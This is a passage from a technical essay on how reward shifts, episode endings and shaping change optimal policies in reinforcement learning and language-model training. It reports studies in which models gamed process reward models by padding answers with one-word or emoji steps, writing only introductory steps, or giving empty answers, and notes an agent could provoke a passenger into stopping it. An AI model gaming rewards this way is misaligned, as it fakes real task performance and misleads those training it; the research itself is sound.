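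DARD's definition has no separate rule for terminal states, and one of its two test environments was built to avoid them. In Bouncing Balls, reaching the goal moves the agent and the goal to new random positions, and every run lasts 400 steps. Wulfe and colleagues chose this so that states and next states would have the same distribution, as EPIC requires. The two distributions do differ in data with terminal states, but by EPIC's formula this only adds a constant to every canonical value, which the correlation removes. By avoiding terminal states, the design also left untested the harm caused by having no rule for them.

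A discounted task with ⊥ written out meets STARC's assumptions if the agent can reach every state. Under the random policy, the original values are 1.9 and 1 for the two intermediate states and 2.355 for the start. VAL then gives −0.355 for "short", 0.355 for the first step of "long" and 0 for everything else. After the shift of −1, the two numbers are 0.5 and −0.5, so the shifted reward is the exact opposite of the original, apart from scale. After the shift of +1, they are −1.21 and 1.21, which are the original numbers scaled up.

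This accuracy depends on the value estimates. If a program keeps counting the shifted reward after termination, every value changes by c/(1 − γ), the changes cancel, and the STARC distance is also 0. To prevent this, the code that trains the value network must use a future value of zero at true endings.

Nyanhongo and colleagues' definition of SRRD excludes terminal states from the set of states that can follow s, so that the steps it needs are more likely to be in the data. This leaves an empty set one step before the end of "long", and the definition doesn't determine a value there. The table therefore treats ⊥ as an ordinary state. SRRD takes account of three rewards in a row, which is enough for this example but not for a longer path. If "long" had six steps worth 0.5 each, a shift of −0.5 would still reverse the choice, but the distance would be only 0.38.

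Their main test of accuracy doesn't address the problem. In a grid where episodes end at a terminal state or after 200 steps, they generate a reward and a randomly shaped version of it, and count a distance between the two as accurate if it is close to 0. They don't mention treating the potential at the terminal state differently. With discounting, a large enough potential there could change the best policy, and a distance that was correctly above 0 would then be scored as inaccurate.

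If it is feasible to estimate the values of a fixed policy, STARC is the best choice for a single known environment where episodes can end. ERC, computed within each starting state, is a useful second measure that takes little computation. EPIC with ⊥ is still useful when the environment may change, if it is read as a warning about episode endings and not as an estimate of regret.

### Auditing a distance

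An audit needs complete episodes from several policies, including some that end early and some that end late. The log for each step should include the state, action, next state, both rewards, and a flag that separates true endings from cut-offs. The log for each episode should include the starting state, length and type of ending. If either reward comes from a network, the log should also include the network's raw output for leaving each terminal state, before the code replaces it with zero.

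1. Compute EPIC in the usual way, then with ⊥ and zero reward after the end. Use the version with averages based on ⊥ if the rewards may contain shaping. Repeat the second calculation with ending steps at their natural frequency and at half of the total weight.

2. Compute STARC with zero future value at true endings, and ERC separately for each starting state. Use the discount factor that the agent will use.

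3. Estimate the shift from the returns. For episodes from the same starting state that reach a true ending, fit

$$G_B = \lambda\,G_A + c\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T}}{1-\gamma} + b$$

where T is the episode's length. At γ = 1 the fraction becomes T. The ratio c/λ is the shift in the units of the first reward, and the swap formula shows whether it is large enough to matter. This needs at least three different kinds of episode, and it works poorly if length and return rise together. A potential C shared by all endings appears as a shift of −(1 − γ)C, so the fit can't tell the two apart, but their effect on behaviour is the same. If the types of ending may have different potentials, add a separate term in γ^T for all but one of them.

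4. Test the audit itself with two altered copies of a known reward. One has a shift before the end that is large enough to reverse the best policy in a small version of the task. The other has ordinary shaping with a potential of zero at every end. A useful measure should be clearly above 0 for the first and close to 0 for the second.

Some disagreements between the results point to a particular cause:

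| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Usual EPIC near 0, EPIC with ⊥ clearly higher | A shift or a nonzero terminal potential |
| EPIC with ⊥ high, STARC near 0 | A difference that doesn't change how policies rank in this environment |
| EPIC with ⊥ rises sharply when endings get more weight | Too few ending steps in the data |
| EPIC with ⊥ near 0, ERC high within each starting state | Missing endings, or small differences per step that add up over an episode |
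| DARD near 0, STARC high | A choice that depends on rewards more than two steps ahead |
| Results change when zeros replace the network's outputs at terminal states | Untrained outputs affecting the comparison |

If the first pattern appears, you can solve a small version of the task exactly under both rewards, with episodes that really stop, and compare the best policies. If the task is too large for that, you can train an agent on each reward and compare episode lengths and how episodes end, as well as returns.

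## Rewarding steps of generated text when the model decides when to stop

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, describe this as a decision process in which the state is the prompt plus the text so far, each action adds a token, and a special end token leads to a terminal state. Other researchers treat a whole reasoning step, such as a line of a solution, as one action. In both cases the horizon varies because the length of an answer "emerges from the model's own policy" (*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, 2026). Training usually also sets a maximum length and counts no reward after it, so the cut-off is also an ending for shaping purposes.

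### One score per answer, or one per step

Many systems give a single reward when the answer is complete, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) does this even for agents that use tools over many turns, rewarding only the last token of the whole interaction. Without discounting, adding a constant to this reward is harmless, because every answer receives it once, whatever its length. The constant can even differ between prompts, since each answer is compared only with other answers to the same prompt. But answers that hit the length limit must receive it too, or it becomes a bonus for finishing.

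A process reward model scores every step, often with a number between 0 and 1 that estimates whether the step is correct. Suppose a 4-step solution has scores of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. A 10-step solution to the same problem repeats itself in the middle and has scores of 0.6, then 0.7 eight times, then 0.8. The model scores the prompt alone at 0.5.

| Reward for each step | 4-step total | 10-step total |
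|---|---|---|
| Score | 3 | 7 |
| Score − 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Rise in score since the previous step | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Rise in score, with the end of the text counted as 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Suppose a correct result earns an additional 1. If we sum the scores, the long solution beats the short one 7 to 4, even when only the short one is correct. If we subtract 1 from each score before summing, the short solution beats the long one −1 to −2, even when only the long one is correct.

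When each step's reward is the change in score, the rewards add up to the last score minus the prompt's score. The prompt's score is the same for every answer, but the last score gives the model a bonus for stopping after a high-scoring step. Setting the score of the finished text to 0, as for any terminal potential, removes this bonus. Answers cut off at the length limit must also get a final score of 0.

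### Training on summed step scores

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems with PPO. The return was the sum of the step scores, plus 5 for a correct answer, so a few highly scored filler steps could add more than a correct answer did. The model soon wrote long strings of very short steps, some of them just a single word or an emoji. One such answer, to a question about the tenth term of a sequence, had a return of 146.42.

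| Reward | Accuracy on the MATH test |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.90% |
| Correctness only | 30.58% |
| Correctness + summed step scores, after 1 pass through the data | 11.16% |
| Correctness + normalised step scores, after 5 passes | 12.36% |
| Correctness + Clip | 30.30% |
| Correctness + Delta | 30.68% |
| Correctness + Clip and Delta | 31.44% |

Normalising the scores only delayed the collapse (accuracy was still 29.66% after two passes). This is unsurprising, because the model can still earn positive rewards by repeating steps with above-average scores.

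Clip subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with 0, so a step never earns more than stopping would. With a threshold of 0.7, both solutions in the example above total −0.1. But with a threshold of 0.8, the totals are −0.3 and −1, so long solutions lose reward for every slightly doubtful step.

Delta gives each step its own score minus the score of the next step, and drops the score of the last step. The total is then the score of the first step, however long the solution is. This differs from potential-based shaping because the model chooses its first step, and because the reward for a step depends on the step after it. The second difference creates an incentive to add filler. PPO credits a step with the rewards from that step onwards, which under Delta add up to the step's own score plus the reward for correctness, or to the reward for correctness alone if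 the step is the last. A filler step with a score of 0.9 therefore gets 0.9 more credit than finishing would, even though it adds nothing to the total. Clipping the scores first removes this incentive, which may be why the combination did best, although its lead over correctness alone is under one point. The evidence that training collapses without either remedy is much stronger than the evidence for how the remedies rank.

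Gao and colleagues also padded correct solutions by hand and recalculated their returns. A length penalty still favoured solutions padded with nonsense or repeated middle steps. Dividing by the number of steps failed when they repeated the last sentence often enough.

### Taking the minimum instead of the sum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, used a process reward model that could give negative scores, but training on the sum of the step scores still collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, the average over five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 before training to about 30. The language model had learned to write introductory "thinking" steps, which scored well, and to leave out the solution, where it could lose points.

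They replaced the sum with the lowest score in the answer. Training on step scores alone then raised the average to 49.3, compared with 48.3 for training on correctness alone. Adding correctness rewards for a tenth of the problems raised it to 53.3.

Using the minimum solves the problem of the constant, because adding c to every step score raises the lowest one by exactly c, whether the answer has 4 steps or 10. The smooth approximation that Cheng and colleagues used in training has the same property, because it is a weighted average whose weights sum to 1 and don't change when every score shifts by the same amount. But an extra step can lower the minimum and never raise it, so this reward somewhat favors short answers. After 270 training steps with step scores as the only reward, the model began to give empty answers or replies such as "Thank you." The process reward model rated these highly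 because it scored each step without information that the answer would end there. A reward for correctness adds the missing check on whether the answer is right when it ends.

Cheng and colleagues also tried subtracting from each step the average step reward of the other answers to the same prompt. This shifts every step reward in an answer by the same constant, and it penalised answers with many steps. The model learned to put everything into one very long step. A constant per step controls the number of steps, but not necessarily the amount of text.

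### Varying the constant directly

*ProRL* (2026) tests the constant in a system that generates sequences of recommendations instead of prose. The researchers tried six offsets between 0 and −1.0 on the reward of every step and recorded sequence length over the first ten passes through the data. With offsets near 0, the sequences quickly grew to the maximum of about ten items, and only a very narrow range of offsets worked. They therefore subtract the estimated average reward per step. This stops the drift in length, but it sets the zero point at the average step, which isn't necessarily the point at which another recommendation stops being worthwhile.

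Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested partial credit for wrong answers in *Cliff*. They had a second language model find the first mistake in each wrong answer, and gave the tokens before the mistake a bonus of adjustable size λ. The baseline was GRPO, a common algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares their scores.

| Training | Average accuracy on mathematics | Average length in tokens |
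|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 61.68% | 1,279 |
| λ = 0 | 65.66% | 1,506 |
| λ = 0.5 | 64.67% | 1,481 |
| λ = 1 | 63.98% | 1,959 |

To explain the lengthening, Han and colleagues compare the push towards the end token with the push towards all other tokens. Under GRPO, answers grow only if correct answers are longer than wrong ones. Under their method, growth requires only that the ratio of correct to wrong length exceed

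$$1-\bar s\left(1+\lambda\,\frac{1-\mu}{\mu}\right)$$

where μ is the share of correct answers and s̄ is the average share of a wrong answer that precedes its first mistake. If both are one half, the ratio must exceed 0.5 at λ = 0, but at λ = 1 any ratio will do. The measured lengths fit this only roughly, since λ = 0.5 produced no more text than λ = 0. Han and colleagues also had to treat answers that hit the length limit as wrong from the first token. Otherwise a model could earn credit for a long, valid argument that never reaches a conclusion.

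### Differences between steps in newer systems

Several recent methods reward progress, measured as a difference between successive states. *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) gives the basic reason for using differences: step scores that are never negative cannot penalise a useless step. It also reports that most differences are zero, so its method looks several steps ahead to find a change.

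Methods differ in how they treat the end of an episode. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) follows the usual rule of setting the potential to zero at the end and using the same discount factor in the shaping term as in the return. *Length Value Model* (2026) uses length predictions as a potential and notes that, if the potential is zero at the end, shaping shifts the return of every answer to a prompt by the same amount. Unlike a length penalty, such shaping therefore doesn't favour shorter answers. *TACO* (2026), which covers agents that use tools, also sets the final potential to zero, but notes that the guarantee is not exact once GRPO normalises rewards within a group.

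In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026), by contrast, the differences add up to the score of the finished response. Adding this sum to the reward would preserve the best policy only if all finished responses to a prompt had the same score, but the score is meant to distinguish between them. It therefore changes the objective, although the paper presents it as shaping that preserves the best policy. Rewarding good reasoning may well be desirable even so.

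Other methods change the objective on purpose. *Tev* (2026) rewards partial progress on long tasks and sets the potential to 1 exactly when the final check passes, so any run that passes still ranks above any run that fails. *SHAPE* (Ai, Shan and colleagues, 2026) estimates the potential of a partial solution from how often short trial completions reach the right answer. It multiplies the next potential by a factor that falls from 1 to 0.9 as the segment of text gets longer, although the return itself has no discount. This mismatch penalises length, and the penalty is larger when the model is close to a solution. Across three models, answers were 23 to 32 per cent shorter than with GRPO, and accuracy rose by 2.6 to 3.8 points.

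With a lower limit of 0.7 instead of 0.9, answers shrank by about another quarter and performance collapsed, because the model cut its reasoning short to avoid the penalty. Ai and colleagues prove that correct answers always receive more reward than wrong ones, but a model deciding whether to continue has to compare a short attempt with a small penalty to a longer one that might not succeed.

Agents that work over many turns face the same choice on a larger scale. Suppose success earns 1, each turn subtracts 0.02, and the agent can give up in one turn. A 14-turn attempt is then worthwhile if its chance of success exceeds 26 per cent, but a 50-turn attempt needs a chance above 98 per cent. A small penalty that only trims wasted turns from short tasks can therefore make the agent abandon almost every long one.

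### Equivalent rewards in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without first learning a separate reward. Rafailov and colleagues show that the trained model nevertheless contains a reward for each token. If π is the trained policy, π_ref the model before training and β a scale, then

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t|s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

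so the reward in the model is the original one plus shaping, with the value V as the potential. Over a complete answer the values telescope to −V(s₀), which depends only on the prompt and cancels when two answers to it are compared.

They define two rewards as equivalent if they differ by Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t) for some potential Φ. For text, this definition is far too broad unless it includes a condition on Φ at the end of the text. A text can be generated in only one way, by adding its tokens in order, so Φ of a text can be set to the total difference between any two reward functions along it. Any two rewards would then be equivalent, even a reward and its negative. Adding a constant c per token would also count as harmless, with c times the text's length as the potential.

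Rafailov and colleagues' theorem avoids this by requiring V = 0 at every terminal state. Two rewards are then equivalent only if their totals differ by the same amount for every complete answer to a prompt. Adding a constant reward per token fails this test whenever answers differ in length. The two answers being compared in the data must also start from the same prompt and run to the end token. If a program cuts off a long answer to save memory, the value at the cut remains in the sum and biases the comparison.

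Some developers divide each answer's summed reward by the answer's length. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small language model, does this because the gap between two summed rewards partly reflects length. After the division, a constant added to every token's reward cancels when two answers are compared. But the leftover −V(s₀) becomes −V(s₀)/N for an answer of N tokens, which no longer cancels between answers of different lengths, so the proof for ordinary DPO doesn't apply.

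### Other reasons why answers get longer

Longer answers don't always mean that the zero point is wrong. People or models that judge whole answers may prefer long ones, in which case even a single final score rewards length. Rafailov and colleagues mention this preference in GPT-4, which judged their summaries. But when they searched more widely for answers that a DPO model rated highly, the summaries became extremely long and won fewer comparisons, so GPT-4's preference cannot fully explain the length there.

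Averaging the training loss can have a similar effect. Standard GRPO divides each answer's loss by its length, so a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer becomes 0.01 per token if the answer has 100 tokens, but 0.001 if it has 1,000. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that this favours short answers among correct ones and long answers among wrong ones. *R²PO* (2026) reports such a pattern on 100 school mathematics problems, where wrong answers grew from 281 to 295 tokens under GRPO while correct ones stayed at 212. A constant reward per step would normally lengthen both.

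*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes Dr. GRPO, a variant that removes the division by length. Averaging over all tokens in the group is another option, but *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) points out that the balance between rewards and penalties then depends on how long the correct and wrong answers are. Agents have a similar problem if the program stores each turn as a separate training example. In an example from *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026), one run succeeds in 14 turns and another fails after 50, so the failure counts 50 times and the success 14 times, although each run earned only one reward.

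Subtracting a constant from every step cannot identify the cause, because it would shorten answers in all of these cases. A better experiment changes one component at a time and keeps the rest of the training identical:

| Change | If summed step rewards cause the growth | If loss averaging causes it | If the judge's preference causes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace summed step scores with differences, counting the end as 0 | Growth stops | Growth continues | Growth continues |
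| Divide every answer's loss by the same fixed number | Growth continues | Wrong answers stop growing | Growth continues |
| Replace the judge's final score with an automatic check of correctness | Growth continues | Growth continues | Growth stops |

Gao and colleagues' comparison comes close to the first row. They used the same algorithm throughout, and length and step count rose sharply when they added summed step scores but not when they added a learned score for the whole answer. This rules out loss averaging as the main cause in their case. If answers still grow longer after all three changes, the reason may be that longer reasoning helps the model. Han and colleagues' result for GRPO suggests checking this by sampling several answers to each prompt and seeing whether the correct ones are already longer than the wrong ones.

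## Using a learned reward in a task that ends differently

A reward that works well in the task where it was learned can fail in a task where episodes end by a different rule. Suppose every training episode lasts three steps, and the correct reward R gives 1 on each. The reward R − 1.5 fits the training data equally well, because it lowers the return of every episode by the same amount, 4.5. In the new task, the agent may stop at any time, and stopping gives 0. If R still gives 1 per step, the agent should continue, but an agent trained on R − 1.5 would stop immediately because each step gives it −0.5.

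| Agent stops after | Return under R | Return under R − 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 0 | 0 |
| 1 step | 1 | −0.5 |
| 2 steps | 2 | −1 |
| 3 steps | 3 | −1.5 |

An agent that follows R completes all three steps, but one that follows R − 1.5 stops immediately and misses a return of 3. No test in the training task could have revealed the problem. Normalising the learned reward to a mean of zero gives R − 1, which makes all four returns 0, so even the smallest estimation error determines what the agent does.

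### New time limits, new discount factors and averaged rewards

A longer time limit can make a shift harmful even if the agent could end the episode in both tasks. Suppose entering a goal takes one step, gives 10 and ends the episode, while every other step gives 0. By the swap formula, wandering until a limit of N steps beats entering the goal if the learned reward contains a shift above 10/(N − 1). This threshold is 1 for a limit of 11 steps and 0.01 for a limit of 1,001. A shift of 0.1 is therefore harmless under the short limit, but under the long one wandering earns 100.1 and entering the goal earns only 10.1.

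Shaping that is harmless at one discount factor can change the best policy at another. If a learned reward contains γ₁Φ(s') − Φ(s) and the agent discounts by γ₂, each step adds an extra (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s') to the valid shaping. In the two-path example, let both intermediate states have a potential of 10 and all other states 0. With γ₁ = 0.9, the learned rewards on "long" are 10, 0 and −9, and their discounted sum is 2.71, the same as without shaping. Without discounting, they add up to 1, so the agent prefers "short", which gives 2, although the original rewards on "long" add up to 3. The last-step correction for a constant shift, c/(1 − γ), also has to be recalculated for the new discount factor.

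Researchers often train several reward models and average them to reduce error, but this also averages their arbitrary shifts. Suppose three models of R in the three-step task have shifts of 0.4, −0.2 and −4.1. The average shift is −1.3, so the agent stops at once, although it would continue under two of the three models. If the agent uses the lowest of the three estimates to be cautious, it follows the model with the shift of −4.1. When a designer adds up rewards for separate goals, such as speed and comfort, the shifts add up too. Subtracting each model's mean over a shared set of steps removes the differences between their shifts, but the zero point is still arbitrary, so the designer has to add one constant based on evidence about the value of ending.

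### The value of leaving a market

Economists face the same problem when they infer a firm's costs from its decisions. In the usual model, a firm chooses in each period whether to be active in a market. It pays an entry cost to start, a fixed cost in every active period, and receives a scrap value when it leaves, for example by selling its land and equipment. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki (2013), in *Identification and Counterfactuals in Dynamic Models of Market Entry and Exit*, a working paper published as an article in 2014, prove that data on entry and exit can't determine these three amounts separately, even if the economist knows the firm's operating profits. The data determine only two combinations of them:

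$$\text{entry cost}-\text{scrap value}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{fixed cost}+\text{entry cost}-\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\text{next period's scrap value}]$$

where β is the discount factor. Most applications therefore set the scrap value to zero, and some set the fixed cost to zero instead.

If the scrap value is constant, the first convention is the same as potential-based shaping. The potential is the scrap value for a firm that was active in the previous period, and 0 for any other firm. With this shaping, leaving earns 0, the entry cost falls by the scrap value, and the fixed cost rises by (1 − β) times the scrap value. The firm's choices stay the same because it can always re-enter and the model never ends. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) calls fixing the reward of one action in each state a normalisation that doesn't limit the preferences the model can represent. This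 holds for the behaviour in the data, but predictions about a changed market can depend on the convention.

Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, work out which predictions don't depend on the convention used to fix the payoffs. In their numerical example, β is 0.95 and the true payoffs are known. The table gives three of the payoffs under each convention and the predicted chance that an inactive firm enters when demand is weak.

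| | True values | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff for leaving | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| Payoff for entering | −9 | 0.5 | −113.5 |
| Payoff for staying, strong demand | 8 | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| Chance of entry, no subsidy | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Chance of entry, subsidy of 0.9 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Chance of entry, entry cost cut by 10% | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |

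Shaping with potentials of 10 and −110 for a previously active firm reproduces the second and third columns of payoffs exactly. The prediction for a subsidy of 0.9 is safe because the subsidy adds the same known amount under every convention, but the prediction for a 10 per cent cut is not, because the cut also scales the shaping term. The cut raises the true payoff for entering by 0.9. With the scrap value set to 0, entering appears to be a gain of 0.5, so the cut lowers the payoff by 0.05 and acts as a tax. With the fixed cost set to 0, the cut acts as a subsidy of 11.35.

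The general results cover tasks that never end:

- **Changed payoffs.** A prediction is safe whatever the transition probabilities only if the change adds known amounts, multiplies all payoffs by the same number, adds one common amount to all of them, or combines these.
- **A removed action.** The prediction is safe if the states, the other payoffs and the other transition probabilities stay the same.
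- **An added action.** Its payoff must be a weighted combination of existing payoffs, plus a known amount, with weights that sum to 1. Its transition probabilities must also match those weights.
- **Changed transition probabilities or discount factor.** If F_a is the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, and J is any reference action, then (I − βF_a)(I − βF_J)⁻¹ must be the same before and after the change for every a.

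An option to stop for a payoff of exactly 0 puts no weight on any existing payoff, so its weights sum to 0 instead of the required 1. Stopping also adds a new state, which the result on added actions doesn't cover, but the three-step example shows the failure directly. A new option with the same payoff and consequences as an existing action, such as waiting, meets this requirement. A designer can therefore sometimes avoid the problem by letting the agent wait until a fixed time limit instead of ending the episode, provided the training data covered waiting.

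Aguirregabiria and Suzuki illustrate the danger of changed transitions with an example in which shops must buy land to enter a market. If average land prices fall by a tenth, shops become less likely to enter at any given current price, because they expect cheaper land later. A model estimated with the scrap value set to zero instead predicts that, at a price equal to the old average, the chance of entry rises from 5.3 to 7.3 per cent. This model treats much of the effect of land prices as a running cost, so lower future prices make being in the market now seem more attractive.

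The convention also matters with real data. Kalouptsidi and colleagues estimated two versions of a model of American farmers who decide each year whether to plant crops. One set the switching costs of not planting to zero, and the other used land sale prices to measure the value of a field. Both gave the same long-run response to higher crop returns, an elasticity of 0.57. But for a change that resembles a fertiliser tax, the first predicted a 32 per cent increase in cropland and the second predicted a decrease. The researchers also used the sale prices to test the assumption of zero switching costs, and rejected it.

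*Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) restates a 2002 result that choice data alone aren't enough to separate the discount factor from the payoffs either. A reward learned under an assumed discount factor therefore also depends on that assumption.

Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learn a reward from an expert in one environment and use it in another with different transition probabilities or a different discount factor. They state that the reward to transfer is undefined without a convention, so they first fix the average reward in each state under a chosen policy. Their method also adds a constant to every reward, which is harmless because their tasks never end.

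### What interruptions reveal

When a person stops an agent, the timing is evidence about what that person dislikes. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, model this with the Termination MDP, a decision process with an observer who can end the episode. Each step has a hidden cost to the observer. After h steps, the observer ends the episode with probability

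$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(b-\sum_{t=1}^{h}c_t\big)}$$

where c_t is the cost of step t and b measures the observer's tolerance. With b = 4, for example, the probability is 1.8 per cent when the costs add up to 0, 50 per cent at 4 and 88 per cent at 6. Costs can be negative, so good behaviour can make up for earlier mistakes. The agent also receives an ordinary reward between 0 and 1 on each step, and 0 after the episode ends.

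Steps without an interruption are also informative, because each shows that the observer tolerated the costs so far. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated cost of an action in a given state at a given time shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n after n visits, up to a constant and logarithmic factors. The constant is large if the probability of an interruption is often close to 0 or 1, because a different cost would then hardly change that probability.

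The practical method uses neural networks to estimate the costs. The agent observes the estimated running total and discounts future rewards by its estimated chance of surviving. The tests used a driving game that rewards overtaking. In the first test, simulated passengers disliked the car collecting coins. The method scored 8.7, compared with 5.9 for an agent that received a fixed penalty for each interruption and 5.3 for one that ignored the cause of interruptions.

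For the second test, five people watched recorded driving and marked 512 points where they would have stopped the car. A model of their choices then acted as the passenger. The method scored 8.3 and the fixed penalty 7.4, a difference well within the variation between runs. A version that also subtracted estimated costs from the reward scored 11.8. These results are good evidence that an agent can learn from interruptions, although no person interrupted the learning agent directly.

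The estimated costs have their own zero point, because a step with zero cost leaves the chance of an interruption unchanged. They don't determine the zero point of the reward, which is separate in the model and assumed to be 0 after the episode ends. If that reward came from a program and contained a shift that made every step negative, the agent would maximize its total reward by annoying the passenger until the passenger stopped the car.

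Interruptions could be used to estimate the reward's zero point if we also assume that people stop the agent when continuing seems worse to them than ending. If their choices follow the standard logistic model, the probability of stopping is 1/(1 + e^V), where V is the value of continuing minus the value of ending. Someone who stops the agent half the time is indifferent between the two. But a passenger who takes the wheel of a self-driving car still gets home, so V compares letting the car continue with driving the rest of the way. That comparison is of little use for a new task in which the car simply parks. The assumption may also fail for people who stop the agent because of past discomfort, since they may not be comparing futures.

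Like equal-length clips, the practical method can fail to reveal a constant added to every cost, because it counts only the costs of the last w decisions. Once an episode has filled this window, adding d to every cost and wd to b leaves the probability of an interruption unchanged. Only the first w − 1 decisions of an episode can distinguish the original values from the shifted ones.

### A procedure for reuse

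1. **Write down both ending rules.** For the old task and the new one, list what can end an episode, whether the agent can influence it, how the algorithm treats time limits, the discount factor, and what happens after the end. If all episodes in the new task have the same length, a constant shift is harmless and the remaining steps are unnecessary.

2. **Decide whether the zero point was measured or assumed.** Comparisons of unequal length, demonstrations by an expert who could end the episode, or a learned reward for the absorbing state can measure it. Normalisation, a bounded output or a convention only assumes it. A measurement carries over only if having finished is worth the same in both tasks.

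3. **If it was assumed, ask people to compare ending with continuing.** Describe what will happen after the end in the new task. In the three-step example, if R is correct and people add up rewards, they prefer three steps to stopping at once 95 per cent of the time. If R − 1.5 is correct, the figure is 18 per cent. Two independent answers in favour of continuing make R about 27 times as likely relative to R − 1.5 as it was before.

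4. **If no such judgement is available, report the range of shifts over which the chosen policy stays best.** Include what the agent would lose if the true shift lies outside it.

Anyone reusing a learned reward should first check whether the agent keeps acting after the task ends. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) compares true termination with "virtual termination", in which the agent continues to act but collects no more reward. Both give the same task return, but the paper's algorithm also applies a constant penalty per decision. The total penalty is the same for every policy under virtual termination, but depends on how long the agent survives under true termination. The paper gives an example of true termination in which leaving out the penalty changes the best policy.

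In the three-step example, suppose the learned reward R is 1 per step and the unknown shift is c. Stopping after k steps then gives k(1 + c), so completing all three steps is best if c is above −1, and stopping at once is best if c is below −1. The training data allow both c = 0 and c = −1.5, so they don't determine which is better. Completing all three steps loses 1.5 if R − 1.5 is correct, while stopping at once loses 3 if R is correct. If the learned reward were R − 1.5 instead, stopping at once would be best for any further shift below 0.5, which is the same boundary because −1.5 + 0.5 = −1.

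If the three steps have rewards of 3, 1 and −1 instead, the range has more parts:

| Shift c | Best time to stop |
|---|---|
| Below −3 | At once |
| Between −3 and −1 | After one step |
| Between −1 and 1 | After two steps |
| Above 1 | After all three |

An agent that plans to stop after two steps can therefore tolerate an error of up to 1 in either direction. In general, the swap formula gives one limit for each alternative policy. Shorter alternatives set the lower end of the range of tolerable errors, and longer ones set the upper end. In a large task, the designer can train agents at several shifts to narrow down where the policy changes.

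Economists have developed a more general form of this kind of report. *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, 2026) replaces conventions such as a zero scrap value with weaker restrictions, such as positive entry costs. It then calculates the lowest and highest outcomes consistent with both the data and those restrictions. The paper applies this method to an earlier study of export subsidies, which had found that subsidising export revenue gave the highest net return and subsidising entry costs the lowest. That ranking holds under some weaker restrictions, but if scrap values can vary between states, subsidising entry costs may give the highest net return.

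A range based on one constant has the same weakness when a task can end in several ways. A robot may finish its work, give up or break down, and each ending may leave its owner in a quite different position, so the report should show results with the value of each ending varied separately.
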